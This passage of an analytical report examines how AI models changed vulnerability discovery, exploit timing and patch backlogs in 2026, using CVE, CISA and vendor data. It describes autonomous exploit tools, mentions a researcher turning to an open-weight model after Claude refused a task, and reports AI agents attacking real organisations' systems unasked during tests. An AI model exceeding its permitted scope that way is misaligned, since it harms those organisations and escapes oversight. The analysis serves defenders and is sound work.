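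The two models' results differed much less in causing crashes than in building exploits, as in Anthropic's earlier Firefox experiment. Opus 4.8's failure on Windows is only weak evidence that it could never succeed, because it had just three attempts at each flaw and came close in several of them.

The experiment left out some of the obstacles in a real attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, without the rest of the browser's defences. The Windows exploits gave full control only to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. The model was also told that each Firefox change was a security fix and given Mozilla's severity rating for the flaw, whereas someone watching Mozilla's code would first have to pick out the important changes. The reported times are for the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, which is a reasonable measure for an attacker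 who runs all the attempts at once. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that its customers face.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But they write that one person can turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. Their results fall somewhat short of that claim. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the fixes in either set, and the Windows work cost over $15,000. Anthropic's specialists had chosen the flaws and built the test machines, although the tools they gave the model for Windows were simple. Still, the results support well the finding that matters most for defenders, that a model can do in hours work that took experts weeks. The open-weight GLM-5.3 later built exploits from Firefox fixes too, so attackers do not need access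 to a restricted model.

The tests also cast doubt on the common practice of deciding which fixes to install first by how likely each flaw is to be exploited. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14, and it gained full control with at least one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". A crash is much less useful to an attacker than full control, so most of the ratings could still be right. But Microsoft based them on what human researchers could do, so an operator who delays the low-rated fixes is assuming that attackers can do no more than that.

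### When a hint is enough

Open-source maintainers discuss proposed changes in public, so a fix may be visible before they release it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described one such case. Willison reports that within about ten minutes of the fix appearing, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for the same type of flaw. Madhavapeddy inferred from this that automated systems were watching public code.

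The timing is suggestive, but automated scanners constantly probe websites for common flaws, so some of these probes may have arrived by coincidence. Ruling that out would require comparing the number of such probes before and after many fixes. Madhavapeddy's own experiment is more informative, because his agents could find the flaw from hints like those in a public discussion. When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the open-weight V4-Pro.

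Attackers began exploiting the PHP flaws of October 2026 before there was a fix to study. The security company Wiz had found the first flaw on 19 August, using its own tool with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within two days, Wiz confirmed that an outsider could take over sites running Drupal or WordPress, two popular systems for managing websites. It reported its findings on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged them four weeks later and planned to release a fix on 22 October.

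Two days before that date, the flaws' CVE numbers leaked onto forums and social media without technical details. The developers announced the coming fix early and moved the release forward by a day. Calif, which had also reported the flaws, then mistakenly published a video that showed an attack working and revealed limited details. According to the PHP Foundation, copies of the video helped people develop working attacks faster. Willison wrote on the day of the release that exploits had been circulating since the night before.

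About 18 hours passed between the video and the scheduled release of the fix. The PHP Foundation's explanation does not depend on AI, and skilled people could have worked from the same clues, so the case can't show how much AI shortened the attackers' work. AI's role in discovering the flaw is clearer. Wiz took two days to turn a new flaw into confirmed attacks on two systems, while PHP's developers released a fix 58 days after the report. That was well within the customary 90 days, but even a well-run process now leaves a long period in which a small leak can be dangerous.

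### Tools in attackers' hands

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group had built it to get past two-factor login in an open-source tool for managing computers, and planned to use it against many targets. Google told the software's maker, which issued a fix. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* states that Google stopped the attack, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that its discovery "may have prevented" it. Even with a working exploit, the group made errors that probably interfered with the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

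Google's later cases involve more automation. In one reported by ITPro, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a team of AI agents. The criminal used a simple request and a set of written instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Stolen logins can be valuable even without a new vulnerability, so this case is better evidence of faster attacks than of better exploits.

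On 16 November, Google announced in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main example, a tool called exploit_agent, automates the N-day route. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, Google found the tool on a server its operator had left exposed. The tool watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, wrote an exploit, and launched it without human help. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that attackers had used it against real targets. According to Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response*, it automated familiar methods rather than inventing new ones.

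That makes the tool more worrying in one way, because an attacker who can use known flaws doesn't need an inventive model. Still, one tool on one server can't show how common such systems are. Google found this one because its operator was careless, and more careful operators would be harder to count. Google also has a product to sell, and its paper *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the findings alongside its AI defence service.

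Other companies have reported similar incidents. Lbath and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a 2025 spying campaign run largely by AI, and a September 2026 report by the firm Gambit Security on autonomous agents that broke into hundreds of online shops for $25 per target. AI agents have also attacked real organisations' systems during tests, without anyone asking them to. These cases show that attackers can use agents, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of all break-ins to them.

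### What the attack records show

If attackers in general had become much faster, the change should eventually appear in public records. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of each flaw's CVE record to its listing by CISA, counting only flaws listed within 90 days. They compared their results with estimates from Mandiant and VulnCheck.

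| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA catalogue | Median time from CVE record to listing | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| CISA catalogue | Share listed on or before the day of the record | 24% to 30% a year, with no trend |
| Public exploit collections | Median time from CVE record to first public exploit code | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, 5 days in 2026 |
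| Mandiant | Average time from fix to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 days in 2023, an estimated −7 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Share exploited by the day of disclosure | Flat |

Mandiant's figure of minus seven days, which seems to contradict the others, means that the first known attack came an average of a week before the fix. The average must include zero-days, and a few attacks that began long before a fix can lower it a great deal.

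The average time from a flaw's fix to its first attack can fall even if attackers exploit N-days no faster. Suppose attackers use ten flaws in one year. They start attacking seven of them 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 19 days after the fix, and the other three, the zero-days, 2, 4 and 6 days before it. The average is about 4 days after the fix. The next year, the only change is that attacks on the three zero-days begin 20, 40 and 60 days before the fix. The average is now 7 days before the fix, but the median is still 2.5 days after it and the share attacked before the fix is still 30%.

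Mandiant's estimate and VulnCheck's flat share can therefore both be right. The estimate also covers 2025, so it can't reflect the models of 2026. Mandiant's figure fell most steeply, from 63 days to 5, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so something other than AI had already made attackers much faster.

Lbath and colleagues' figures from CISA's catalogue stop in mid-July 2026, because they allowed at least 104 days for an attack to appear after each record. At that point, Mythos Preview had been available to selected organisations for about three months, and GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public. The PHP attacks and Google's report on exploit_agent came later still. The flat figures are good evidence that AI had not transformed the timing of attacks by the early summer of 2026, but they can't show what happened in the autumn.

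The catalogue would also miss some kinds of speed-up. It records when CISA lists a flaw, which can be later than the first attack. If attackers cut the time they need from one day to one hour, and CISA always took three days to confirm an attack, the measured time would fall only from four days to about three, and both values are within the range of past years. AI could also lead attackers to exploit many more flaws, including obscure ones they get to several weeks after disclosure. The median time could then increase even as the number of attacks rose.

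The figures for public exploit code are also a poor measure of what attackers can do in private, because a criminal who builds an exploit with AI has no reason to publish it. The longer delay in 2026 may simply mean that researchers were writing demonstrations for many more flaws, some of which interested nobody at first.

Future records may mislead in the opposite direction. Willison reports a claim by Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, that GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign CVE numbers by August, up from two or three days. If CVE records appear later, attacks will seem to come sooner after them, even if attackers are no faster. Measuring from the release of the fix would avoid this problem.

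Unlike Lbath and colleagues, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) found that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Both findings can be true if attackers are exploiting more flaws each month but not exploiting each one sooner. If Google means that the time to attack has shortened, the public records up to mid-July do not support that claim.

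### Why the records might be flat

Lbath and colleagues offer several explanations for the flat figures but say the records can't yet distinguish between them. Attackers may not be using AI on a large scale, they may be using it in ways the catalogues miss, or defenders may be keeping up with more dangerous flaws. Other data could test each explanation.

| Explanation | What else should be true | Data that could show it |
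|---|---|---|
| Attackers rarely use AI agents | Investigators find few traces of agents in break-ins | Incident reports that name the attacker's tools |
| The catalogues miss AI-assisted attacks | Attacks occur on flaws that CISA lists late or never | Decoy machines, victims' reports and insurance claims |
| Defenders are absorbing the attacks | Attempts increase but successful break-ins do not | Counts of attempts and break-ins, and the time operators take to install fixes |

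No one has measured what share of break-ins are AI-assisted. That fits the first explanation, but investigators often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote an exploit, because an agent and a human attacker may send a victim's server the same data. Google could describe exploit_agent in detail because it had found the actual tool. To estimate how common such tools are, investigators would need to examine a large sample of attackers' servers, or at least record in every case whether they looked for signs of an agent.

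Decoy machines, set up only to attract and record attacks, could test the second explanation. According to Lbath and colleagues, Amazon reported that its decoys recorded attempts to exploit the PHP flaw before the flaw was made public. If decoys regularly recorded attacks on newly fixed flaws days before CISA listed them, or on many flaws that CISA never listed, there would be a real change that the catalogue doesn't show.

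The third explanation, that operators have become fast enough to cancel out a large gain in attackers' speed, has the least support so far. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. Hive Security, also citing Verizon, reports that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way into a victim's systems and appeared in 31% of breaches. Operators who leave most known flaws open for months are unlikely to have become that fast.

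The same figures suggest that faster exploit-writing might have a limited effect at first, because an attacker who can already choose among many unfixed flaws gains little from one more exploit. That attacker may instead be limited by the work of choosing victims, moving through their networks and collecting money. The evidence most likely means that few attackers were using capable agents on a large scale before the summer of 2026, and that those who were had little need for new exploits. The autumn's incidents could be the start of a change that will appear in the records only in 2027.

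Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The count stayed between 60 and 100 in each of the four years before 2025. A count well above 100 for 2026 would suggest that attackers were finding or buying more zero-days, although better detection would also raise the count.

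### What changes for novices, criminals and states

Novices have gained most clearly in finding simple flaws. Otto's case fits a broader pattern in the CVE records. Lbath and colleagues found that people or groups not credited in any earlier record received 70% of discovery credits in the first ten months of 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Many of these newcomers may be experienced professionals, and the credits cover people who report flaws, not those who misuse them. Still, the rise is hard to dismiss because the share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. There is much less evidence that novices can carry out a whole attack. The criminals with the zero-day exploit in May spoiled it through their own errors, and they had presumably got further than most beginners would.

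Organised criminals probably gain the most from faster N-day exploits, because they can attack whoever has not updated. An exploit that costs $2,000 to build and works on 500 exposed machines costs $4 per machine. The criminals need only a supply of recent fixes and a way to find machines that lack them, and a tool like exploit_agent could provide both continuously. A group that once waited for someone else to publish an exploit could attack sooner, while many more machines were still vulnerable.

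Whether this pays depends on how easily the criminals can turn access into money. Smart contracts are unusually direct targets because they hold money themselves. In a simulation, Anthropic had agents examine 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws. The agents running its own Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each found two new flaws and built exploits worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, or about 8 cents per contract. Epoch AI's estimate of how fast AI prices fall implies that the same search would be 13 times cheaper a year later. It would then cost about $267, and the profit would rise to more than $3,400. But other people could run the same search, so the easy flaws would soon be gone.

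States also use AI to study vulnerabilities. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that a North Korean group used AI to analyse published flaws in bulk and check whether exploits for them worked, while Chinese groups used it to look for flaws in the software built into devices. A state can already pay for experts and exploits, so cheaper access matters less to it than to a criminal group, but AI saves it time. Calif's WeChat project is probably the closest public example of what a state team could do, since it combined AI with experts who knew what to attack. If Calif's estimate is roughly right, a small team can now do in about nine days work that used to take a larger team months, and a state with several such teams could prepare many more operations at once.

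States' gains may also be the last to appear in public records. A criminal group that attacks thousands of machines soon attracts attention, but a spying operation may use a zero-day against a handful of targets and try to stay hidden. If the old average of 312 days before disclosure still holds, a zero-day that a state first used in April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, would typically stay undisclosed until early 2027.

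## What defenders have gained

Defenders' gains are easier to count than attackers' because many software makers publish their fixes. In 2026 defenders found and fixed far more flaws than in any earlier year, but they found them much faster than they could fix them. A known flaw also stays dangerous until operators install the fix.

### From a finding to a fix

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard shows how far its models' findings in open-source software had got by 2 November 2026:

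| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Fixed by a maintainer | 629 |

Findings are delayed both before they are reported to maintainers and afterward, while they wait to be fixed. The outside firms had yet to review most of the candidates, and about 4,100 of the findings they had confirmed had not gone to maintainers through the firms' reports. Some of those were duplicates, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. It sent nearly two-thirds of its reports to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Maintainers still had about 4,460 reported flaws to fix.

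The second queue, of reported flaws waiting to be fixed, is growing quickly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported about 21 more per day while maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting. The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers will decide that some reports don't need a fix and may fix others without Anthropic noticing. But even if all 629 known fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them after more than five months, well past the customary 90 days.

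Critics count even fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since then. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's total rose from the 421 that Garrity recorded to 629. Garrity could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard. Fixes are a small share of the reports by either count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither count includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners find and quietly fix in their own software.

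Delays in reporting flaws waste some of the work of finding them. VulnCheck counted 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find a flaw while it waits to be reported, attackers can too. Even after a fix is published, companies can take months to install it.

### More flaws, more of them severe

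The rise in findings also shows in the public CVE records, which Lbath and colleagues compared with those of earlier years.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |

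The monthly count of CVE records nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The count rose for every class of vulnerability. Six of the organisations that issue them accounted for two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft.

Software makers seem to have gained more than outside researchers. The number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, while the number from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, grew by a factor of 1.6. Vendors' records had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year between 2019 and 2025, and third parties' records had been growing faster than vendors' since 2022. A new ability to search their own source code could explain why vendors suddenly pulled ahead, whereas access to the code can't, because they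 had always had it.

The share of records rated critical or high rose even when Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuing organisations fixed, from 38% in 2023 to 42%, 46% and then 57% in the last four months they measured. A change in who issues the records therefore does not fully explain the rise in severity. But severity ratings involve judgement, so a change in how issuers score flaws could also raise the share.

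Severe flaws that had gone unnoticed for at least ten years were recorded 6 to 11 times as often per month from July to October as in 2025. This is consistent with evidence that models can find flaws that human auditors and fuzzers had missed. But most of the increase came from a general rise in vulnerability records, and the share of old flaws rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The age of a flaw is known for most Linux kernel records but only 2% to 3% of the rest, so these figures are weak evidence about other software.

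AI is the most likely cause of these changes, but the records don't prove it. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as finder, and the increase in such records accounts for about 4% of the total increase. AI's true share must be higher, because most records name no tool and more than half name no finder. Newcomers received 70% of the credits, as one would expect if AI had made the work easier, but more people searching with older tools would also produce more records. To settle the question, issuers would have to ask finders which tools they used and publish the answers.

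### Which reports get fixed

Whether a maintainer fixes a flaw seems to depend heavily on how it is reported. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes, some of which began before language models could find flaws.

| Programme | How the report arrives | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Part of the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Google's Project Zero | Selected by experts | 376 | 93% |
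| Google's Big Sleep | Selected reports from an AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports from an AI system | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot | In bulk, from a Linux fuzzer | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk, after expert review | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | In bulk, after expert review | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk, without outside review | 3,216 | 5% |
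| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk, to bounty programmes | 1,060 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws in curated reports but only 5% to 26% of those in bulk reports. The bulk reports include syzbot's, which a conventional fuzzer generated from 2019 to 2023, so the low rate is not unique to AI.

The programmes differ in too many other ways to blame the gap entirely on bulk reporting. A programme that sends 87 reports can choose the most serious flaws, and maintainers fix serious flaws first. Maintainers have also had less time to deal with Anthropic's newest reports. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October the company began sending unreviewed findings to open-source projects that sign up for its scanner. Some of its direct reports were therefore only weeks old at the time of the count. But time can't explain the whole gap, because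 even the most generous estimate for Anthropic's reports up to May, 39%, is well below the figure for the worst curated programme.

Patch the Planet, which OpenAI set up with the security firm Trail of Bits, tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by supplying fixes. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged patches at the June launch. By November, maintainers had accepted 69% of the patches the programme offered, but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it had reported. Good patches evidently help, but maintainers still have to read them, test them and take responsibility for them.

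### When the finder can change the code

Companies that search their own code avoid much of this delay. An outsider who finds a flaw has to persuade a maintainer that it matters, and the maintainer then has to reproduce it and fit the repair around other work. A company's own engineers already know what the program should do, can run all its tests, and decide when to release the next version.

Firefox is the best-documented case. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities fixed in all of 2025. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser, 180 of them high severity. Pesoli and colleagues explain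 that Mozilla could handle so many because it had built its AI harness on top of its existing fuzzing system, which already connected to the tools it uses to remove duplicates, track bugs, check patches and prepare releases. Most volunteer projects have no comparable system.

Microsoft's monthly updates have grown even faster. They covered 169 flaws in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, published by the antivirus company ESET. In November, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Some of these flaws may not be in Microsoft's own code, since only 208 of the 571 in June were direct Microsoft records.

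Anthropic said in May that open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them. By contrast, it said its business customers had used Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Any paying customer could use Opus 4.7, so defenders could get much of the benefit without access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic did not say how severe those 2,100 flaws were or how many others the customers had found but not fixed.

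The largest totals are the hardest to interpret. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, but a verified flaw may still be unfixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems. That is nearly 29 times the number of fixes it has recorded in other people's open-source projects, but an "issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in high totals because it sells the models that found these problems.

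OpenAI's Defense Factory, which repairs software for the company's partners, provides one of the few measures of how good AI-written fixes are. Partners later withdrew only 0.53% of its fixes. That is strong evidence that the fixes rarely broke anything important, but weaker evidence that they removed the flaws, because a team will notice a broken login page within hours but may not notice an incomplete fix until someone attacks the flaw. In the older study of human-written security fixes, about 7% had failed to remove the flaw completely. A fair comparison would require checking a sample of the Defense Factory's fixes for the same kind of failure.

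### A steady median and a growing backlog

The usual time to fix a flaw has barely changed, despite the large increase in reports. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives software makers 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, but the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

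Chrome's developers have become slightly faster at fixing vulnerabilities reported by outsiders, with a median time of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days, possibly because those vulnerabilities were more serious or the reports included better evidence.

The steady median is limited evidence that maintainers are keeping up. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so they may not represent the reports that are now overwhelming maintainers. The median also excludes unfixed flaws. Suppose a project receives 100 reports one year and 1,000 the next, and fixes 90 flaws each year in a median of 100 days. The median stays the same, but the number of unfixed flaws rises from 10 to 920.

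The same problem affects Anthropic's statement in May that a severe flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the severe flaws by then, so the average left out the slower repairs. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for severe flaws in January 2027. A shorter period leaves attackers less time to find the same flaw in secret. But if these flaws take as long to fix as those the Zero Day Initiative reports, most fixes will arrive after the deadline.

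### The strain on maintainers

The change has been sudden for small projects. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years, then more than 40 in a single month in the summer of 2026. Willison quotes him as saying that about 75% of the reports contained something that needed attention, so ignoring the bad ones won't solve the problem. Craig-Wood already uses AI to sort reports and draft fixes, but reviewing the results still takes a huge amount of his time.

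Larger projects have had to delay other work. PostgreSQL, a database that many companies depend on, usually publishes a new version in September. According to Willison, version 19 came out two months late, mainly because the team had to deal with security reports. The team's May update fixed 11 vulnerabilities (PostgreSQL, 2026), and its August update fixed 28. The project also had to skip version 18.5 because of a regression, a change that breaks something that used to work (PostgreSQL, August 2026 announcement).

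Even people who search their own code for flaws need time to check the fixes. Willison and a colleague, Alex Garcia, audited their database tool Datasette with three leading models, then spent almost a week on the fixes. For most of the flaws, one of them wrote a test that exposed the problem and the other wrote the fix, so that two people examined each one. In its guide for developers, the open-source security foundation OpenSSF (2026) warns that AI patches often treat a symptom instead of the cause or break a neighbouring feature, and it advises projects to require automated tests and human review.

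Researchers who find flaws are running into limits too. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Yan Shoshitaishvili, one of the Arizona State University researchers who found the Linux flaw described earlier, said his team could no longer report flaws as fast as it found them. The team's reports include detailed research and a proposed fix. The US government has set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate discovery and repair, but coordination alone doesn't give maintainers more time.

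Hurried patching can also break working systems. In November a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Experts quoted by The Straits Times consider the surge in patches a major cause of some outages.

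That is plausible. If one security fix in 2,000 causes a serious outage, a company that ships 60 fixes a month would have an outage about once every three years. At 1,200 fixes a month, it would have one about every seven weeks, even if its engineers were just as careful. But nobody has published the share of patches that cause outages, and Microsoft partly blamed its outage on a failed server upgrade. Some of the November outages may have had nothing to do with AI.

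### Whether the flaws will run out

The strain would be temporary if defenders could eventually find most of the flaws. That depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful, a question the security writer Bruce Schneier raised in 2014. Suppose an attacker secretly knows one flaw in a program, and defenders find and fix 100 flaws at random. The attacker's flaw has a 50% chance of being fixed if the program had 200 flaws, but only a 1% chance if it had 10,000.

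Optimists expect the current surge to end once AI has checked existing code. WeLiveSecurity argues that AI could review the past 30 years of software, a task too large for people, while developers use the same tools to remove bugs from new code before they release it. Pessimists reply that defenders can never catch up by fixing bugs one by one, because developers keep adding new ones.

Both could be partly right. If developers add *a* flaws to a program each year and defenders remove a fraction *f* of those present, the number of flaws settles at *a*/*f*. With 300 flaws added and 30% removed each year, it settles at 1,000. Doubling the share removed or halving the number added lowers that to 500. The number won't reach zero while developers keep adding flaws, but a program that starts with 10,000 becomes much safer as the number falls.

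Past evidence is mixed on whether finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer to find. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear decline in new flaws in mature software and another that found fewer new flaws in OpenBSD after years of audits. But the OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview later found dates from 1998, so the earlier decline may have meant that auditors had found what their methods could detect, while many other flaws remained.

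The Arizona State team's results support the same conclusion. Using older GPT models, the team first found around 300 flaws in the Linux kernel. It found about 600 after improving its workflow, with Mythos's reported 479 kernel flaws as a benchmark, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. Each improvement exposed flaws that the previous search had missed, so a search with one method can't show that code is free of flaws.

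Lbath and colleagues see no sign that flaws are running out in the code whose age they could determine, and the monthly number of CVE records was still rising in October. The rise doesn't prove that many flaws remain, because the count would also rise early in a search for a small number of flaws if more people joined each month. A better test would be to scan the same unchanged code repeatedly with the same model and budget, fix everything it found, and then see how many more flaws a newer model found. If each newer model found fewer severe flaws, the supply would probably be running low.

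### Protection that does not depend on finding every flaw

Defenders can also make flaws less common, harder to reach or less damaging. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 such defences. Their top grade requires a measured improvement in security at scale, confirmed by a second organisation or over several years, and reported by someone other than the vendor.

| Measure | Evidence | Main result |
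|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
| Removing code that outsiders can reach | Moderate | Tailoring the Linux kernel to one use removed 50% to 85% of the code open to attack |
| Automatic updates | Moderate | Silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 for manual ones |
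| Separating parts of a program | Moderate | Reports of one type of Chrome flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
| Limiting each user's access | Weak | Experts advise it, but nobody has measured its effect |

Only memory-safe languages, which prevent a program from misusing memory, earned the top grade, but most of their benefit is for new code. AI has so far translated programs of only a few thousand lines from C into the memory-safe language Rust, while the Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines. Memory-safe languages also don't prevent missing permission checks or broken business rules, and they would have prevented only a minority of curl's 2026 vulnerabilities.

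Removing unnecessary code also removes any flaws in it, including flaws nobody has discovered. Anthropic used a model to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger can reach without logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used tool for controlling computers remotely. Removing code may also remove a feature that somebody needs.

Automatic updates shorten the most dangerous period, which starts when a fix is released and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Yet even 27 days to update half of the machines is far too slow if an attacker can build an exploit in hours. Faster updates would help, but they would also spread a faulty patch to more machines before anyone noticed the problem, so companies that speed up installation need a quick way to roll back patches.

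No study has tested any of these measures against attackers who use AI. Using memory-safe languages and removing code should hold up best, because they eliminate flaws that an attacker could otherwise find. Separating the parts of a program is less certain to work, since a capable agent may find a second flaw that lets it cross from one part to the next. The agent would still have to find and exploit two flaws instead of one, and defenders would have an extra chance to stop it.
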